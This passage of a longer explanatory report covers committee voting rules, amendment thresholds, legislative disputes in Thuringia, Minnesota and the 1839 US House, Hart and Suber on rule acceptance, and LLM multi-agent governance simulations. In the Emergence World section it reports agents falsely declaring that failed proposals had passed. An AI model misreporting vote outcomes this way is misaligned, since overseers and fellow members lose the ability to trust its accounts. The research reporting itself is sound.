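The conclusion depends on these conditions. If indifferent members always vote to keep the existing rule, a majority vote among three people also survives, whatever beliefs about future proposals the members share. So does a rule under which one member has a veto but needs a partner's support to pass anything. If a rule only has to survive under at least one shared belief, every rule under which two opposing camps cannot both win passes the test. If it has to survive under every shared belief and indifferent members may vote against it, even dictatorship fails.

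Gafni's theorem shows how much a committee depends on a rule that its members cannot change: each of them has a vote. It does not predict that the committee will end up with a dictator. The foundation probably appoints the members of the grants committee, and five of them cannot take away the other four's votes by winning an appeal. An assistant that let its simulated members adopt any rule would give them powers that the real members lack.

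Gafni is mainly interested in organisations that decide by votes on a blockchain, where people can buy voting power. He cites a study of four large ones, which found that the three or four biggest holders together could decide almost every vote. However, those holders may have bought their power rather than voted it to themselves.

He also doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection. He warns that a group able to decide budgets, appointments and emergencies by ordinary vote can turn the higher rule into a "dead letter". In the grants committee, five votes might be enough to elect a chair who reads "advocacy" narrowly, or to fund a litigation group's research under another heading. Neither vote would formally change the six-vote threshold, so a simulation that checked only whether the five could amend the rule would miss both.

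An amendment rule can also fail to protect a quota because everyone wants the same change. Suppose the nine members belong to three groups of three and expect three equally likely proposals, each opposed by a different group and supported by the other two. If grants need seven votes, every proposal fails, and each member gets her way only on the one she opposes. With a quota of six, all three would pass, and each member would get her way on two. All nine would therefore vote to lower the quota, so even requiring unanimity to change it would not protect it. A more general version in Gafni's paper applies to any quota above two-thirds, but not to the committee's threshold of six out of nine.

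### Do rules inherit disagreements about outcomes?

Riker called institutions "congealed tastes" and argued that they could not provide lasting stability. If some majority can always overturn any policy, people who lose under the existing rules will try to change the rules. Members also choose the rules by voting, so disagreement about policy becomes disagreement about rules, although rules usually change more slowly than policies.

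In work from 1979 onwards, Kenneth Shepsle, another political scientist, showed that a legislature can reach a stable decision even when a majority would prefer something else, because its rules prevent that alternative from coming to a vote. For example, a committee may control which bills reach the floor, or members may be allowed to amend only one part of a bill at a time. Members may also hesitate to vote to replace the rules themselves when they cannot be sure what new ones would produce.

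Barbera and Jackson's model supports parts of both arguments. Its voters judge each rule only by the decisions they expect from it, much as Riker supposed. But disagreement about quotas is more orderly than disagreement about policy can be, because each voter has a favourite quota and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. So if the group votes on quotas by a fixed majority rule, the median voter's favourite cannot lose. In the five-voter example, a quota of 2 would be stable if changing it took three votes. The quota keeps changing only because each change also alters the number of votes needed for the next one.

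Rules that divide something valuable among the members are less stable. Suppose three colleagues rank three offices in the same order. The two who don't have the best office can always vote to move up one place each and send its occupant to the worst. After each move, a different pair can do the same. Requiring unanimity would stop this, because every move makes someone worse off. Thakur (2021) studied the procedures that organisations use to allocate positions and other goods, and found that a procedure's stability depends on the voting rule and on how closely the members' preferences are correlated.

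A group may also reject a rule change it would like because of the further changes that would follow. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy, even though both groups would be better off under a constitutional monarchy that lasted.

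Members of the grants committee could reason the same way about the plan to give only five of them a vote. Suppose they expect three of the five to exclude the other two soon afterwards. A member without a vote gets her way half the time, compared with 64 per cent now. If everyone knows which two will be excluded, those two will refuse to support the plan, and it will fail with only three votes.

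If nobody knows who will be excluded, the plan may still go ahead. Each of the five members then has a 60 per cent chance of getting her way 75 per cent of the time and a 40 per cent chance of getting it 50 per cent of the time. This averages 65 per cent, slightly more than now. Foresight therefore protects the existing rule only if enough members can tell that they would lose.

Gafni used a computer to test the effect of foresight on every weighted voting rule for three, four and five members (1,683 rules in the five-member case). With four or five members, some rules that short-sighted members would have replaced were stable when members had foresight. Some of these were better for the members as a group than the rules that had been stable without foresight. He did not establish whether this is true of larger groups.

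In a simulation, whether a rule survives can therefore depend on how many steps ahead members look. The assistant should not assume that they look ahead indefinitely. A member who worries that overriding the advocacy rule will make the next rule easier to override is looking two steps ahead, and her statements in the minutes may show this.

### Where the models fit a small committee badly

The models assume that opinions are independent, but committee members listen to each other. Suppose the three voters with a 0.2 probability of favouring change always ended up agreeing. Each would then get her way under any quota and have no reason to care about the rule. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge that some kinds of correlation would undermine their results, because a voter might no longer have a single favourite quota with less attractive ones on either side.

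They also assume that a voter cares as much about getting a change she wants as about stopping one she opposes. In the three-voter example, moving from majority rule to unanimity reduces a voter's chance of winning a change she wants from 0.072 to 0.008, and increases her chance of stopping one she opposes from 0.768 to 0.800. The loss is twice the gain, so she will prefer unanimity if she minds an unwanted change more than twice as much as she values a wanted one. Members of a grants committee might feel this way about advocacy if one controversial grant could damage the foundation's reputation. Such a committee could keep a six-vote threshold because all its members like it, even if the basic model predicts that they would lower it.

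Barbera and Jackson also take the agenda as given. In practice, someone has to propose a rule change, and the chair may decide whether members vote on it before or after the grant. The derivation of the effective quota assumes that they vote on the rule first. If the chair takes the grant first and the deadline passes before the committee meets again, five supporters who could have lowered a six-vote threshold get no chance to do so in time.

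All these models also assume that everyone knows the existing rule and how many votes it takes to change it. In versions A and C, members may disagree about s. In version B, they may disagree about S, because they may dispute whether an appeal can set aside the threshold. The formula for the effective quota cannot settle either dispute.

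## Who decides which rulebook governs?

In version C of the grants example, the committee's own rule requires six votes and the parent foundation's bylaws require only a majority, so members can agree about what every rule means and still disagree about whether five votes are enough. Parliamentary manuals deal with such conflicts by ranking the documents. This usually works, but it does not settle the question if members dispute the ranking, have not yet adopted any rules, or do not accept the chair's authority.

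### The usual ranking

*Robert's Rules of Order* gives top rank to any law that regulates how the organisation holds its meetings. The organisation's charter comes next, if it has one, followed by its bylaws, its special rules of order, the parliamentary manual it has adopted, and its customs. A lower source applies only where it doesn't conflict with a higher one. The US House follows Jefferson's Manual, a guide Thomas Jefferson wrote for the Senate, except where it conflicts with the House's own rules and orders, according to *Cannon's Precedents, Volume 10*.

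Under this ranking, the supporters should win version C, because a foundation's bylaws outrank a rule that one of its committees made for itself. But the opponents can accept the ranking and still argue that the two rules do not conflict, because the bylaws only set a minimum and a committee may require more. They might also call the six-vote rule a deliberate exception if the foundation's board approved it. Members therefore have to decide whether two rules conflict before they can apply the ranking.

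The ranking itself comes from the manual, which ranks near the bottom and normally binds an organisation only because the bylaws adopt it. So quoting the manual will not persuade a member who denies that it applies.

Somebody also has to apply the ranking. Normally the chair makes a ruling and members can appeal it, but this requires a chair who will call a vote, a quorum, and a settled list of members. In Thuringia in 2024, Minnesota in 2025 and the US House in 1839, legislators had to open a session while one of these was missing or in dispute.

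### A chair who would not call the vote

On 26 September 2024, the parliament of the German state of Thuringia met for the first time after an election. Its oldest member presides until the members elect a president. That member was Jürgen Treutler of the AfD, a far-right party that had won 32 of the 88 seats, more than any other party. The rules of procedure left over from the previous parliament gave the largest party the right to nominate the president.

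Three days before the meeting, Verfassungsblog's *Demokratische Diskontinuität* (2024) noted that many people feared the AfD would use the election to obstruct the parliament. Two other parties, the CDU and the BSW, had therefore proposed changing the rules of procedure before the election.

Treutler refused to put their agenda to a vote. His side argued that the parliament had to elect a president under the existing rules before it could change them, while the CDU and BSW cited the parliament's constitutional right to make its own rules. The AfD's opponents held 56 seats and would have won a vote easily, but Treutler decided whether to hold one.

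The CDU went to the state's constitutional court. According to a briefing by the parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024), the court held on 27 September that Treutler's refusal was unconstitutional and ordered him to proceed as the motion had asked. He complied the next day, and the members changed the rules and elected a president from the CDU.

According to a Verfassungsblog article, the dispute over whether the new Thuringian parliament could begin by amending the rules rested on a false premise. The "discontinuity" in the article's title is a German doctrine under which a parliament's unfinished business and internal rules lapse when its term ends, so the old rules bind new members only if they adopt them. Gold and Gupta made a similar argument about the US Senate, but the Senate's continuous membership counts against it there, whereas every seat in the Thuringian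 parliament had just been up for election.

A simulation of only the members' votes would have correctly predicted that they would change the rules, but it would have missed the two days in which they could not vote. That delay may be too long for a committee with a deadline.

### A disputed quorum in Minnesota

In the Minnesota House of Representatives, members disagreed about how many of them had to be present. Voters had elected 67 Republicans and 67 Democrats, but a court found that one Democrat did not meet the residency requirement. This left 67 Republicans, 66 Democrats and a vacancy. AP's *Minnesota high court sides with Democrats in struggle with Republicans* (2025) explains that the Democrats stayed away from the Capitol to keep the Republicans from exploiting their temporary advantage.

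The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Simon v. Demuth* (2025) describes the opening day, 14 January. Steve Simon, the secretary of state, called the House to order, counted 67 members, decided that this was not a quorum and adjourned the meeting. The Republicans stayed and elected a fellow Republican, Lisa Demuth, as Speaker.

Both sides relied on the same clause of the state constitution: "A majority of each house constitutes a quorum to transact business." Simon counted all 134 seats, which made a quorum 68. The Republicans counted only the 133 sitting members, which made it 67.

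Each side's choice of presiding officer depended on whether it thought 67 members were a quorum. By statute, the secretary of state presides until the House elects a Speaker, which it does if a quorum is present. Demuth was therefore the Speaker if 67 members were enough, and otherwise Simon was still presiding. The Republicans could have overruled Simon by 67 votes to none, but the vote would have counted only if 67 members were a quorum.

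That evening Simon and three Democrats asked the state's Supreme Court to decide. The Republicans answered that the dispute was for the House to settle, since the constitution lets each house determine the rules of its proceedings. The court agreed that judicial and legislative power were hard to separate here. But it held that judges decide what the constitution means, and that Simon, an executive officer with a statutory duty to preside, could bring the case.

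On the number itself, the Republicans argued that "each house" must mean only the current members, because other clauses of the constitution use a different phrase, "members elected" to each house, to cover every seat. The court rejected this argument. The constitution leaves the size of each house to statute, the statute sets it at 134, and neither mentions vacancies. The clauses on overriding a veto also use both phrases, and an 1883 decision had treated them as equivalent when it ruled that two-thirds of a quorum was not enough.

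The court ruled on 24 January that a quorum was 68 members. It did not issue a formal writ, because it assumed that the parties would comply without one. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Supreme Court sides with DFL and Simon, says 68 House members needed* (2025) reported that nobody yet knew whether the Democrats would end their boycott. The Democrats returned on 6 February under a power-sharing agreement, and the House elected Demuth again.

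An assistant that used the wrong quorum would still have named the right Speaker, but it would have been wrong about the terms on which she took office and about whether anything the 67 members did in the meantime was valid.

### A House without an agreed membership

The US House of Representatives met on 2 December 1839 without agreement on who its members were. Five Whigs held certificates from the governor of New Jersey for five of the state's seats, but five Democrats disputed the result and claimed the same seats. Without those seats the Democrats led by 119 to 118, so whoever filled them could decide which party controlled the House. The Constitution makes the House the judge of its own members' elections, but the House had to decide who could vote before it could judge the New Jersey election.

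*Hinds' Precedents, Volume 1*, a collection of House rulings, describes what followed. When Hugh Garland, the clerk of the previous House, reached New Jersey in the roll call, he said he could not choose between the claimants and offered to come back to the state after finishing the others. Members objected. Garland then declined to put any question to a vote without general consent, because no quorum had answered the roll and the House had no rules. At first he refused even motions to adjourn. On the third day he noticed that the Constitution lets fewer than a quorum adjourn from day to day, and after that he would put a motion to adjourn to a vote, but nothing else.

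Members disagreed about where Garland's authority came from. Henry Wise of Virginia said it came from usage, supported by an ordinance of 1785 and a resolution of 1791. John White of Kentucky replied that these bound the new House no more than the last House's rules did. Daniel Barnard of New York argued that a clerk stays in office until the House appoints a successor, and that Garland could put to a vote any question the House could consider, which was more power than Garland claimed.

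Eventually John Quincy Adams, the former president, proposed to put a question to the members himself. Barnwell Rhett of South Carolina asked Garland again whether he would put questions and got the same answer. Rhett then moved that the oldest member take the chair and, when that member declined, proposed Adams. Rhett put the motion to a vote from the floor, and it passed. No written rule allowed him to do this. The members then unanimously adopted the previous House's rules, as far as they applied. According to *Congress Profiles*, the House took more than two weeks to organise and needed 11 ballots to elect a Speaker.

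Rhett had made much the same motion in 1837, but the members tabled it and let the clerk continue. The result was different in 1839 because the clerk had stopped doing his job, not because of any new text in the rules.

Since 1860, a House rule has said that the clerk decides questions of order, subject to appeal, until a Speaker is chosen. But Hinds points out that the House adopts its rules after it chooses a Speaker, so the rule is only persuasive, not binding, while the clerk presides. Any body that adopts its rules after its first meeting has begun faces the same problem.

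### Where the chain of rules ends

The grants committee's six-vote rule binds members because the foundation's bylaws let committees make rules. The bylaws are binding because the law lets foundations govern themselves this way. The law is binding because a legislature enacted it under a constitution, but no further document makes the constitution binding.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that such a chain ends in a practice, the shared way officials identify which rules are valid. He called this the rule of recognition. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he gives examples of what officials might look to: an authoritative text, an act of the legislature, custom, the declarations of particular people, or past judicial decisions. In a very simple kingdom, the only test might be whether the king enacted the rule.

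Officials use the rule of recognition to test other rules, but they have nothing to test it against. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which was a metre long because people agreed to treat it as the standard. He thought an observer could discover a society's rule of recognition only by watching what its officials do. The practice can also shift without anyone intending it. Gardner explains in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)* that officials think they are only applying the rule, but their decisions gradually develop it.

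The officials who matter in a committee include the chair who announces results, the secretary who writes the minutes and the treasurer who pays the grants. If the treasurer pays a grant that received five votes and nobody complains, this is evidence about which rules the committee recognises, even if one of its documents requires six votes.

This account fits the three legislatures fairly well. The Minnesota court did not need a writ because it expected both parties to treat its reading as final, including the one that had denied its right to decide. Hart thought that when courts settle an unforeseen fundamental question, they sometimes gain the authority to decide it only afterwards, because people accept the decision. Then, he wrote, "all that succeeds is success". Rhett's motion also gained its authority afterwards, because people accepted it.

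A procedural decision can take effect even if not everyone accepts it. In December 1849, when the House again had no Speaker, Robert Toombs of Georgia was speaking out of order. The clerk called a vote on whether he could continue and announced that the House had ruled against him. Toombs denied that the clerk could call a vote while he had the floor, and he kept talking until the next roll call was under way. The decision still took effect because the House carried on with its business.

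### The scorer and the rule

Hart argued in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that a rule can depend on what officials accept without being whatever they decide. He imagined a game in which the players keep score themselves and then appoint a scorer whose decisions are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A player can therefore correctly complain that the scorer got it wrong, even though the decision stands. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer cannot make a mistake because the only rule is that he awards whatever he likes.

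As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out, Hart accepted that courts make new rules where existing ones run out, and denied only that this turns their work into scorer's discretion. He also thought that a game can survive some bad decisions, but that if the scorer keeps ignoring the scoring rule and the players accept it, they have started playing a different game.

Members who vote on an appeal are in the scorer's position. In version B, five members can make a final ruling that a grant to a litigation group needs only five votes, and they can still be wrong about what the rule means. A simulation that predicts the outcome of an appeal only by counting who wants the grant treats the committee as if it were playing scorer's discretion.

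Majorities in the US Senate have reversed correct rulings, but the Senate still does not operate by scorer's discretion, where the only rule is whatever the scorer decides. In September 2025, the majority's first precedent did not cover the next cloture vote, so it had to reverse the chair a second time, a step it could have skipped under scorer's discretion.

An assistant can use a committee's minutes to judge whether members treat a rule as binding. Members who do will cite it even when it works against them, and will criticise a wrong decision as wrong even if they cannot reverse it. If members mention a rule only when it helps their side, the assistant has more reason to predict their procedural votes from the outcome they want.

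### An amendment clause that amends itself

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that a chain of rules could not end in a clause that permits its own amendment. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, sets out the puzzle as a deduction, which also works with the grants committee's six-vote threshold:

1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, six members vote for it.
2. Six members have voted for a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if, and only if, five members vote for it.
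3. Therefore the new clause is valid.

An amendment with exactly five votes is valid under the new clause but invalid under the first premise. The conclusion contradicts a premise it supposedly follows from, so the deduction fails. Ross inferred that no clause can validly replace itself with one that conflicts with it.

One could object that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross's defenders can reply that the new clause still gets its authority from the old one, so the deduction representing that transfer needs the old clause as a premise.

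Ross's own solution was an unwritten rule above the written ones. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. The unwritten rule authorises changes to the written clause but can never be changed. Suber thinks Ross mistakes the need for such a rule for evidence that it exists. Nobody enacted it, and the only reason to believe in it is that it would remove the contradiction.

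Hart's simpler reply was that legislators who make a new rule are exercising a power, and it is not clear that this is a deduction. If it isn't, a contradiction between the old clause and the new one does not make the new one invalid. Ross had also argued that a clause referring to itself is meaningless, like the sentence "This very statement is false", because nobody can establish what it is about. Hart answered that an amendment clause also refers to many other clauses, which gives it a definite meaning.

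Suber goes further and concedes that the contradiction may be real. He denies that it matters, because people make a rule law by accepting it as law. When he wrote, 47 American states had amended their constitutions' amendment clauses, and no court had struck down any of these changes as contradictory. He also argues that a purely deductive view of law is self-defeating. If every valid rule must follow from an earlier valid rule, each one needs an infinite chain of earlier rules. No legal system has such a chain, so no law would be valid.

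Acceptance can also validate a change that no existing rule permits. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 did not provide for revision by convention, but the legislature called a convention anyway, and the convention's work became the constitution of 1913. Suber thinks people are much less likely to accept a change that bypasses the prescribed procedure, though he treats this as a fact about people, not logic. An assistant simulating a committee should assume the same of its members unless the committee's history suggests otherwise.

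One objection to this theory is that it is circular, since acceptance seems to have authority only because people accept that it does. Suber considers the circularity harmless and prefers it to an endless series of higher rules. Another objection is that the theory explains which rules are in force but not whether they should be. This gap is serious for someone deciding whether to obey a rule, but it matters less for predicting whether nine committee members will obey it.

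The larger problem for prediction is that acceptance may come only after the decision, so the assistant cannot look it up beforehand. In 1839, nobody could have known from any text that the members would follow Rhett.

### A dispute in Nomic

Suber invented a game, Nomic, in which players change the rules as they play. Douglas Hofstadter described it in *Scientific American* in 1982, and researchers have since based experiments with language models on the idea. On each turn a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die for points. The first to reach 100 points wins.

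The game starts with 29 rules, and players can change all of them. The 16 rules that Suber calls immutable must first be made mutable by a unanimous vote. One of these expressly permits a change that repeals the rule authorizing it, so Ross's puzzle cannot stop play. Another requires players to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that players should not be able to change at least this one. Suber disagreed, and thought that players who repealed it would deserve the consequences.

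If players disagree about a rule, the player seated before the one taking a turn becomes the Judge. The Judge's decision stands unless all the other players vote to overrule it. Until they do, the Judge settles every question that arises, including whether he or she is properly the Judge.

Players can still disagree about which rules are in force. At first a rule change needs a unanimous vote. After two complete rounds the requirement drops automatically to a simple majority, unless players have already changed it. Suppose one of five players joined late, and the group disagrees about whether the second round is over. A player proposes letting a majority of the players other than the Judge overrule the Judge, and the vote is three to two in favour.

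The Judge, who voted against the proposal, rules that the second round is not over and the proposal has failed. The three supporters vote to overrule her. The old rule requires the votes of all four other players to do this, while the new rule requires only three. Their vote therefore overrules the Judge only if the proposal passed, which is the question she ruled on.

Under another Nomic rule, if nobody can determine with finality whether a move is legal, the first player who cannot complete a turn wins. But the players would first have to agree that the question has no final answer, and the Judge thinks she has given one. In practice, the dispute ends when somebody takes the next turn and the others accept it. Suber thought acceptance might explain the rules of a game even better than it explains law, because people choose whether to play.

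### When acceptance is split

Hart recognised that officials may stop sharing a rule of recognition, and he called a legal system in that condition pathological. He did not specify how much agreement a system needs, but Suber reads him as requiring a majority, not unanimity.

A majority may not be enough to settle which rulebook governs. In 1841 Rhode Island still operated under a 1663 royal charter that favoured large landowners. Small landowners and people without the vote held their own convention, and a large majority of those voting ratified the constitution it wrote. They elected Thomas Dorr as governor, but the charter governor refused to step down. President John Tyler backed the charter government, which put down Dorr's movement by force. It then called a convention that conceded enough to the rebels for voters to adopt a new constitution in 1842. The US Supreme Court later declined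 to decide which government had been lawful.

Dorr appealed to a popular vote, while his opponent relied on the established charter. Dorr's side had more votes but lost because the president and the people with troops recognised his opponent. Many committees also depend on somebody outside the room who can refuse to carry out a decision.

### What the assistant needs to know in version C

In version C, the committee's past practice is evidence along with the text of the two documents. Suppose the minutes show that three earlier advocacy grants got exactly five votes. The chair declared each of them lost, and nobody cited the foundation's bylaws, not even two members who now support the litigation grant. This is good evidence that the committee accepts its own six-vote rule. The evidence is weaker if no one knew about the bylaws, because members may change their minds once someone reads the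 bylaw aloud.

If all nine members vote on the chair's ruling, five votes can reverse it under the committee's rules, and five is also a majority under the bylaws. Because both documents require the same number of votes, both sides have a reason to accept the result, which the two sides in Minnesota lacked. The opponents could still refuse, claiming that setting aside the six-vote rule amounts to amending it, which takes six votes, or that only the foundation's board can interpret its bylaws.

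Abstentions can remove even this agreement. Suppose three supporters of the grant think the bylaws govern, the four opponents think the committee's rule governs, and the other two supporters abstain because they think only the board can decide. Suppose also that "majority" in the bylaws means a majority of votes cast. The chair rules that the bylaws govern, an opponent appeals, and the committee votes four to three to reverse the ruling.

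| If this document governs | Votes needed to reverse the ruling | Effect of the 4–3 vote | Document that then governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's bylaws | a majority of those voting | the ruling falls | the committee's rule |
| The committee's rule | five | the ruling stands | the foundation's bylaws |

The vote leads to the other document whichever one the assistant starts with, and reading them more carefully will not resolve this. If the chair had ruled that the committee's rule governs, only three members would have voted to reverse him. The ruling would have stood under both documents, and the grant would have failed.

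The loop is only theoretical, since the real committee would do something next. The two members who abstained might give way to the chair, or they might move to ask the board. If the four opponents joined them, knowing that the deadline may pass before the board replies, the motion would carry six to three.

To predict which, the assistant needs to know whom the two undecided members usually follow, whether the board has ever reviewed the committee's rules, and how quickly the board answers. It also needs to know whether the foundation's treasurer would pay a grant that passed with five votes before the board had approved it. If she would not, the assistant should focus on predicting the board's decision.

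## What have simulations with language models shown about changing rules?

If the members of a simulation are to play out the rules themselves, they need to be able to change them. In several recent experiments, groups of language-model agents have written, amended and repealed rules by vote. But the researchers' software nearly always sets the number of votes a rule needs, and the agents cannot dispute the count.

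### Six agents and a blank constitution

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of giving a group of agents its rules. In the first, called deliberation, the agents proposed rules and voted on them. In the second, called evolution, a search program tested many sets of rules beforehand and imposed the best one. A control group had no rules. Six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, played three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a shared pool, and trading. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the worst-performing agent.

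The deliberating agents started with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments to add, modify or repeal a rule. An amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against it. The researchers had switched off the debate stage, so an agent could attach a reason to its proposal, but the other agents could not reply.

The score below rewards productivity and survival and subtracts points for conflict. Because of the eliminations, it could not go much above 0.6.

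| Game | No rules | Deliberation | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Shared pool, contributions multiplied by 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Shared pool, contributions multiplied by 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The evolved rules for the shared pool required every agent to contribute all ten of its tokens each round and to punish any agent that gave less. These rules worked well when the pool grew. When the researchers made the pool shrink but kept the same rules, the agents went on destroying value, and the evolved rules scored lowest. The deliberating agents, which could adapt their rules, did slightly better than agents with no rules in both versions. These scores measure how well the rules served the group, not whether frozen or played-out rules better predict a committee's decision.

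None of the 30 deliberation runs produced a rule telling agents to pay to punish each other. In 29 runs, the agents adopted penalties, such as a smaller share of resources, but expected the overseer or the software to impose them. Neither did, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. The result could also be specific to the one model that every agent ran on.

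The agents could change any rule in their constitution, but not the ten-turn schedule, the limit of two proposals or the majority vote. An agent could have proposed a rule that future amendments need five votes, but the software would still have applied a simple majority. None of the three deliberated constitutions that the paper prints in full contains such a rule.

### A Nomic without self-amendment

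Suber's game Nomic inspired *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025). Its agents, which ran ten open-source models, received short cases about regulating AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned ten points and a tie earned five.

Unlike Nomic's players, the agents could not change the voting or scoring rules, though they could write any laws about the cases.

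Nomic players might well have wanted to amend the scoring rule. If every agent scores in a tie, a group of five earns 25 points from a deadlock and only 10 from agreeing on a winner. In groups made up of a single model, Llama 2 agents voted for themselves in 87 per cent of rounds and Qwen3 agents in 74 per cent. In groups of ten different models, no model did so in more than 44 per cent. The scoring was the same in both kinds of group, so it cannot explain the difference by itself, but it makes the self-voting harder to interpret as stubbornness.

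### A constitution that contains its own amendment rule

Project Sid, a 2024 simulation by the company Altera, placed large groups of agents in the video game Minecraft for four hours. The agents took up specialised roles and spread cultural norms, including a religion. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe Project Sid's governance as "soft norms" and contrast it with their own simulation, in which votes can permanently change the world.

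Emergence World ran for 15 days with ten agents in each of five worlds. At a town hall, the agents could vote to amend their constitution, add or remove agents, and redistribute credits. Under Article 1 of the constitution, a proposal passes when at least 70 per cent of all agents vote for it. The agents could amend this article too, so formally they could have changed a second-order rule. Akkil and colleagues report no attempt to do so, though they do not list every amendment. It is also unclear whether amending the article would have changed how votes were counted. A separate language model, the Town Hall Administrator, carries out the proposals that pass.

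The simulation also gave the agents grounds for a dispute about which rules apply, though they apparently never argued about it. Article 1 counts all agents, but in the paper's description of the platform, proposals go to the eligible agents who are present. If five of the ten agents were at the town hall, a proposal would need seven votes under Article 1 and four under the platform description. Only three agents survived in the world that mixed several models, which raises the question of whether to count empty seats, the same question that divided the Minnesota House.

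The agents did disagree about which rules were in force. In the mixed world, one agent announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" after the vote on it had failed, and 37 hours after a proposal was rejected, another agent insisted that it had passed. Akkil and colleagues could label both claims false because a database recorded every vote. A committee has no such database, and a mistaken announcement can stand if nobody objects in time, as happened in the society with the donation limit.

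In the world that ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents added 32 articles and cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour. In the world that ran on GPT-5-mini, nobody voted. The 98 per cent probably overstates how far the Claude agents agreed, because a proposal passed automatically once six other agents had joined its proposer. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of fewer than six per proposal, so up to three opponents of a successful proposal may never have voted on it. These figures come from one run of each world.

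### Voting on who has to leave

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a shared fishery and let them write laws as short computer programs. The software tested each law on a copy of the simulated world, showed the voters a preview of its effects, and enacted it if a majority approved. Laws could change catch limits, penalties, savings and the membership of the group, but the agents could not change how laws were enacted. Rehm fixed majority voting as the rule, except in one variation where a single agent could enact laws alone.

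However, the power to remove members lets a majority change the voting rule indirectly. Three agents could expel the other two and then decide everything among themselves, much as five members do in Gafni's example. Rehm's agents rarely used this power, even when the fishery could not feed all five. The table covers 2,171 proposals by agents running eight different models.

| Type of law | Share of proposals (%) | Passed (%) |
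|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6 | 35.4 |
| Welfare payments | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| Removal, with the member named in the preview | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| Removal, with nobody named in the preview | 4.5 | 7.1 |

Laws that name a victim may differ from other removal laws in other ways, so Rehm also ran a controlled test that varied when a single removal law would take effect. The law received 8 per cent of votes in favour when it applied immediately and the preview named the member, compared with 55 per cent when it applied only in a later round and the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. In a separate test, one sentence of framing raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

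The wording of the question could affect the result of a simulated procedural vote. An assistant could ask the simulated members of the grants committee whether the chair's ruling should stand, or whether five votes are enough to fund a group that sues polluters, and the answers might differ. Real members may also respond to wording, as Senator Collins did to the choice of procedure in May 2025, but nobody has shown that models and people respond to wording in the same way or to the same degree.

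When fish were plentiful, Rehm's agents lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 75 per cent of runs with self-government and 52.5 per cent without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were too scarce to feed everyone, the figures were 2.5 per cent and zero.

### How a few words can change a decision

A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, after giving every possible next token a score. If it always picks the token with the highest score, the same starting point produces the same transcript. At some positions, called branch points, the two best tokens have almost equal scores. A tiny change inside the model can then change which one it picks, and everything written afterwards may differ.

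Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for branch points in a committee of five agents running Qwen2.5-7B. The committee spent 20 rounds choosing among three designs for universal health coverage, under a procedure it could not change. The researchers altered the model's internal state at selected tokens and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 per cent) where the top two token scores were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where they were far apart. Some of the alterations were very large, and the first rate falls to about 4 per cent without the two largest sizes.

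Most changes of wording are harmless, so Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the altered transcripts to the end of the deliberation. Four led to a change in a later preference or decision, and three ended with a different final decision. Because the text had already changed in all 15, three in 15 is not the rate at which ordinary runs reach a different decision, but it does show that a few words can be enough to change the outcome. When the researchers reran the model without intervening, all 16 reruns reproduced the original exactly, so an assistant that tested its simulation by repeating it would have found it perfectly stable.

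A close procedural vote makes this problem worse. Suppose chance details of wording give each of the five supporters in version B a 3 per cent chance of switching sides in the simulation, independently of the others, and the opponents never switch. One switch is enough to defeat the attempt to overturn the chair's ruling, so the probability that the predicted result changes is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. With seven supporters, three would have to switch, and the probability would be about 0.1 per cent.

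The format of the discussion also affects the answers. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, put 1,250 yes-or-no questions, most of them legal, to GPT-5-mini. They compared the answers it gave on its own with those from three fixed formats: a panel that discussed and then voted, a courtroom with a judge, and a dialogue with critics. Each format changed between 7.5 and 10 per cent of the answers, but only about half of the changes were corrections, so accuracy stayed much the same.

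Some of that difference was probably chance. On 250 questions about privacy policies, a panel of three that voted without discussion disagreed with the single model on eight. Two rounds of discussion raised the number to 15. An assistant that compares two procedures therefore has to run each several times before it can attribute a difference to the procedure.

### Simulations of real bodies

The most accurate results concern the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated its meetings in five stages and reported high accuracy. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) outperformed MiniFed with agents that read economic data, debated the options and voted. It was right 93.75 per cent of the time on meetings from 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings.

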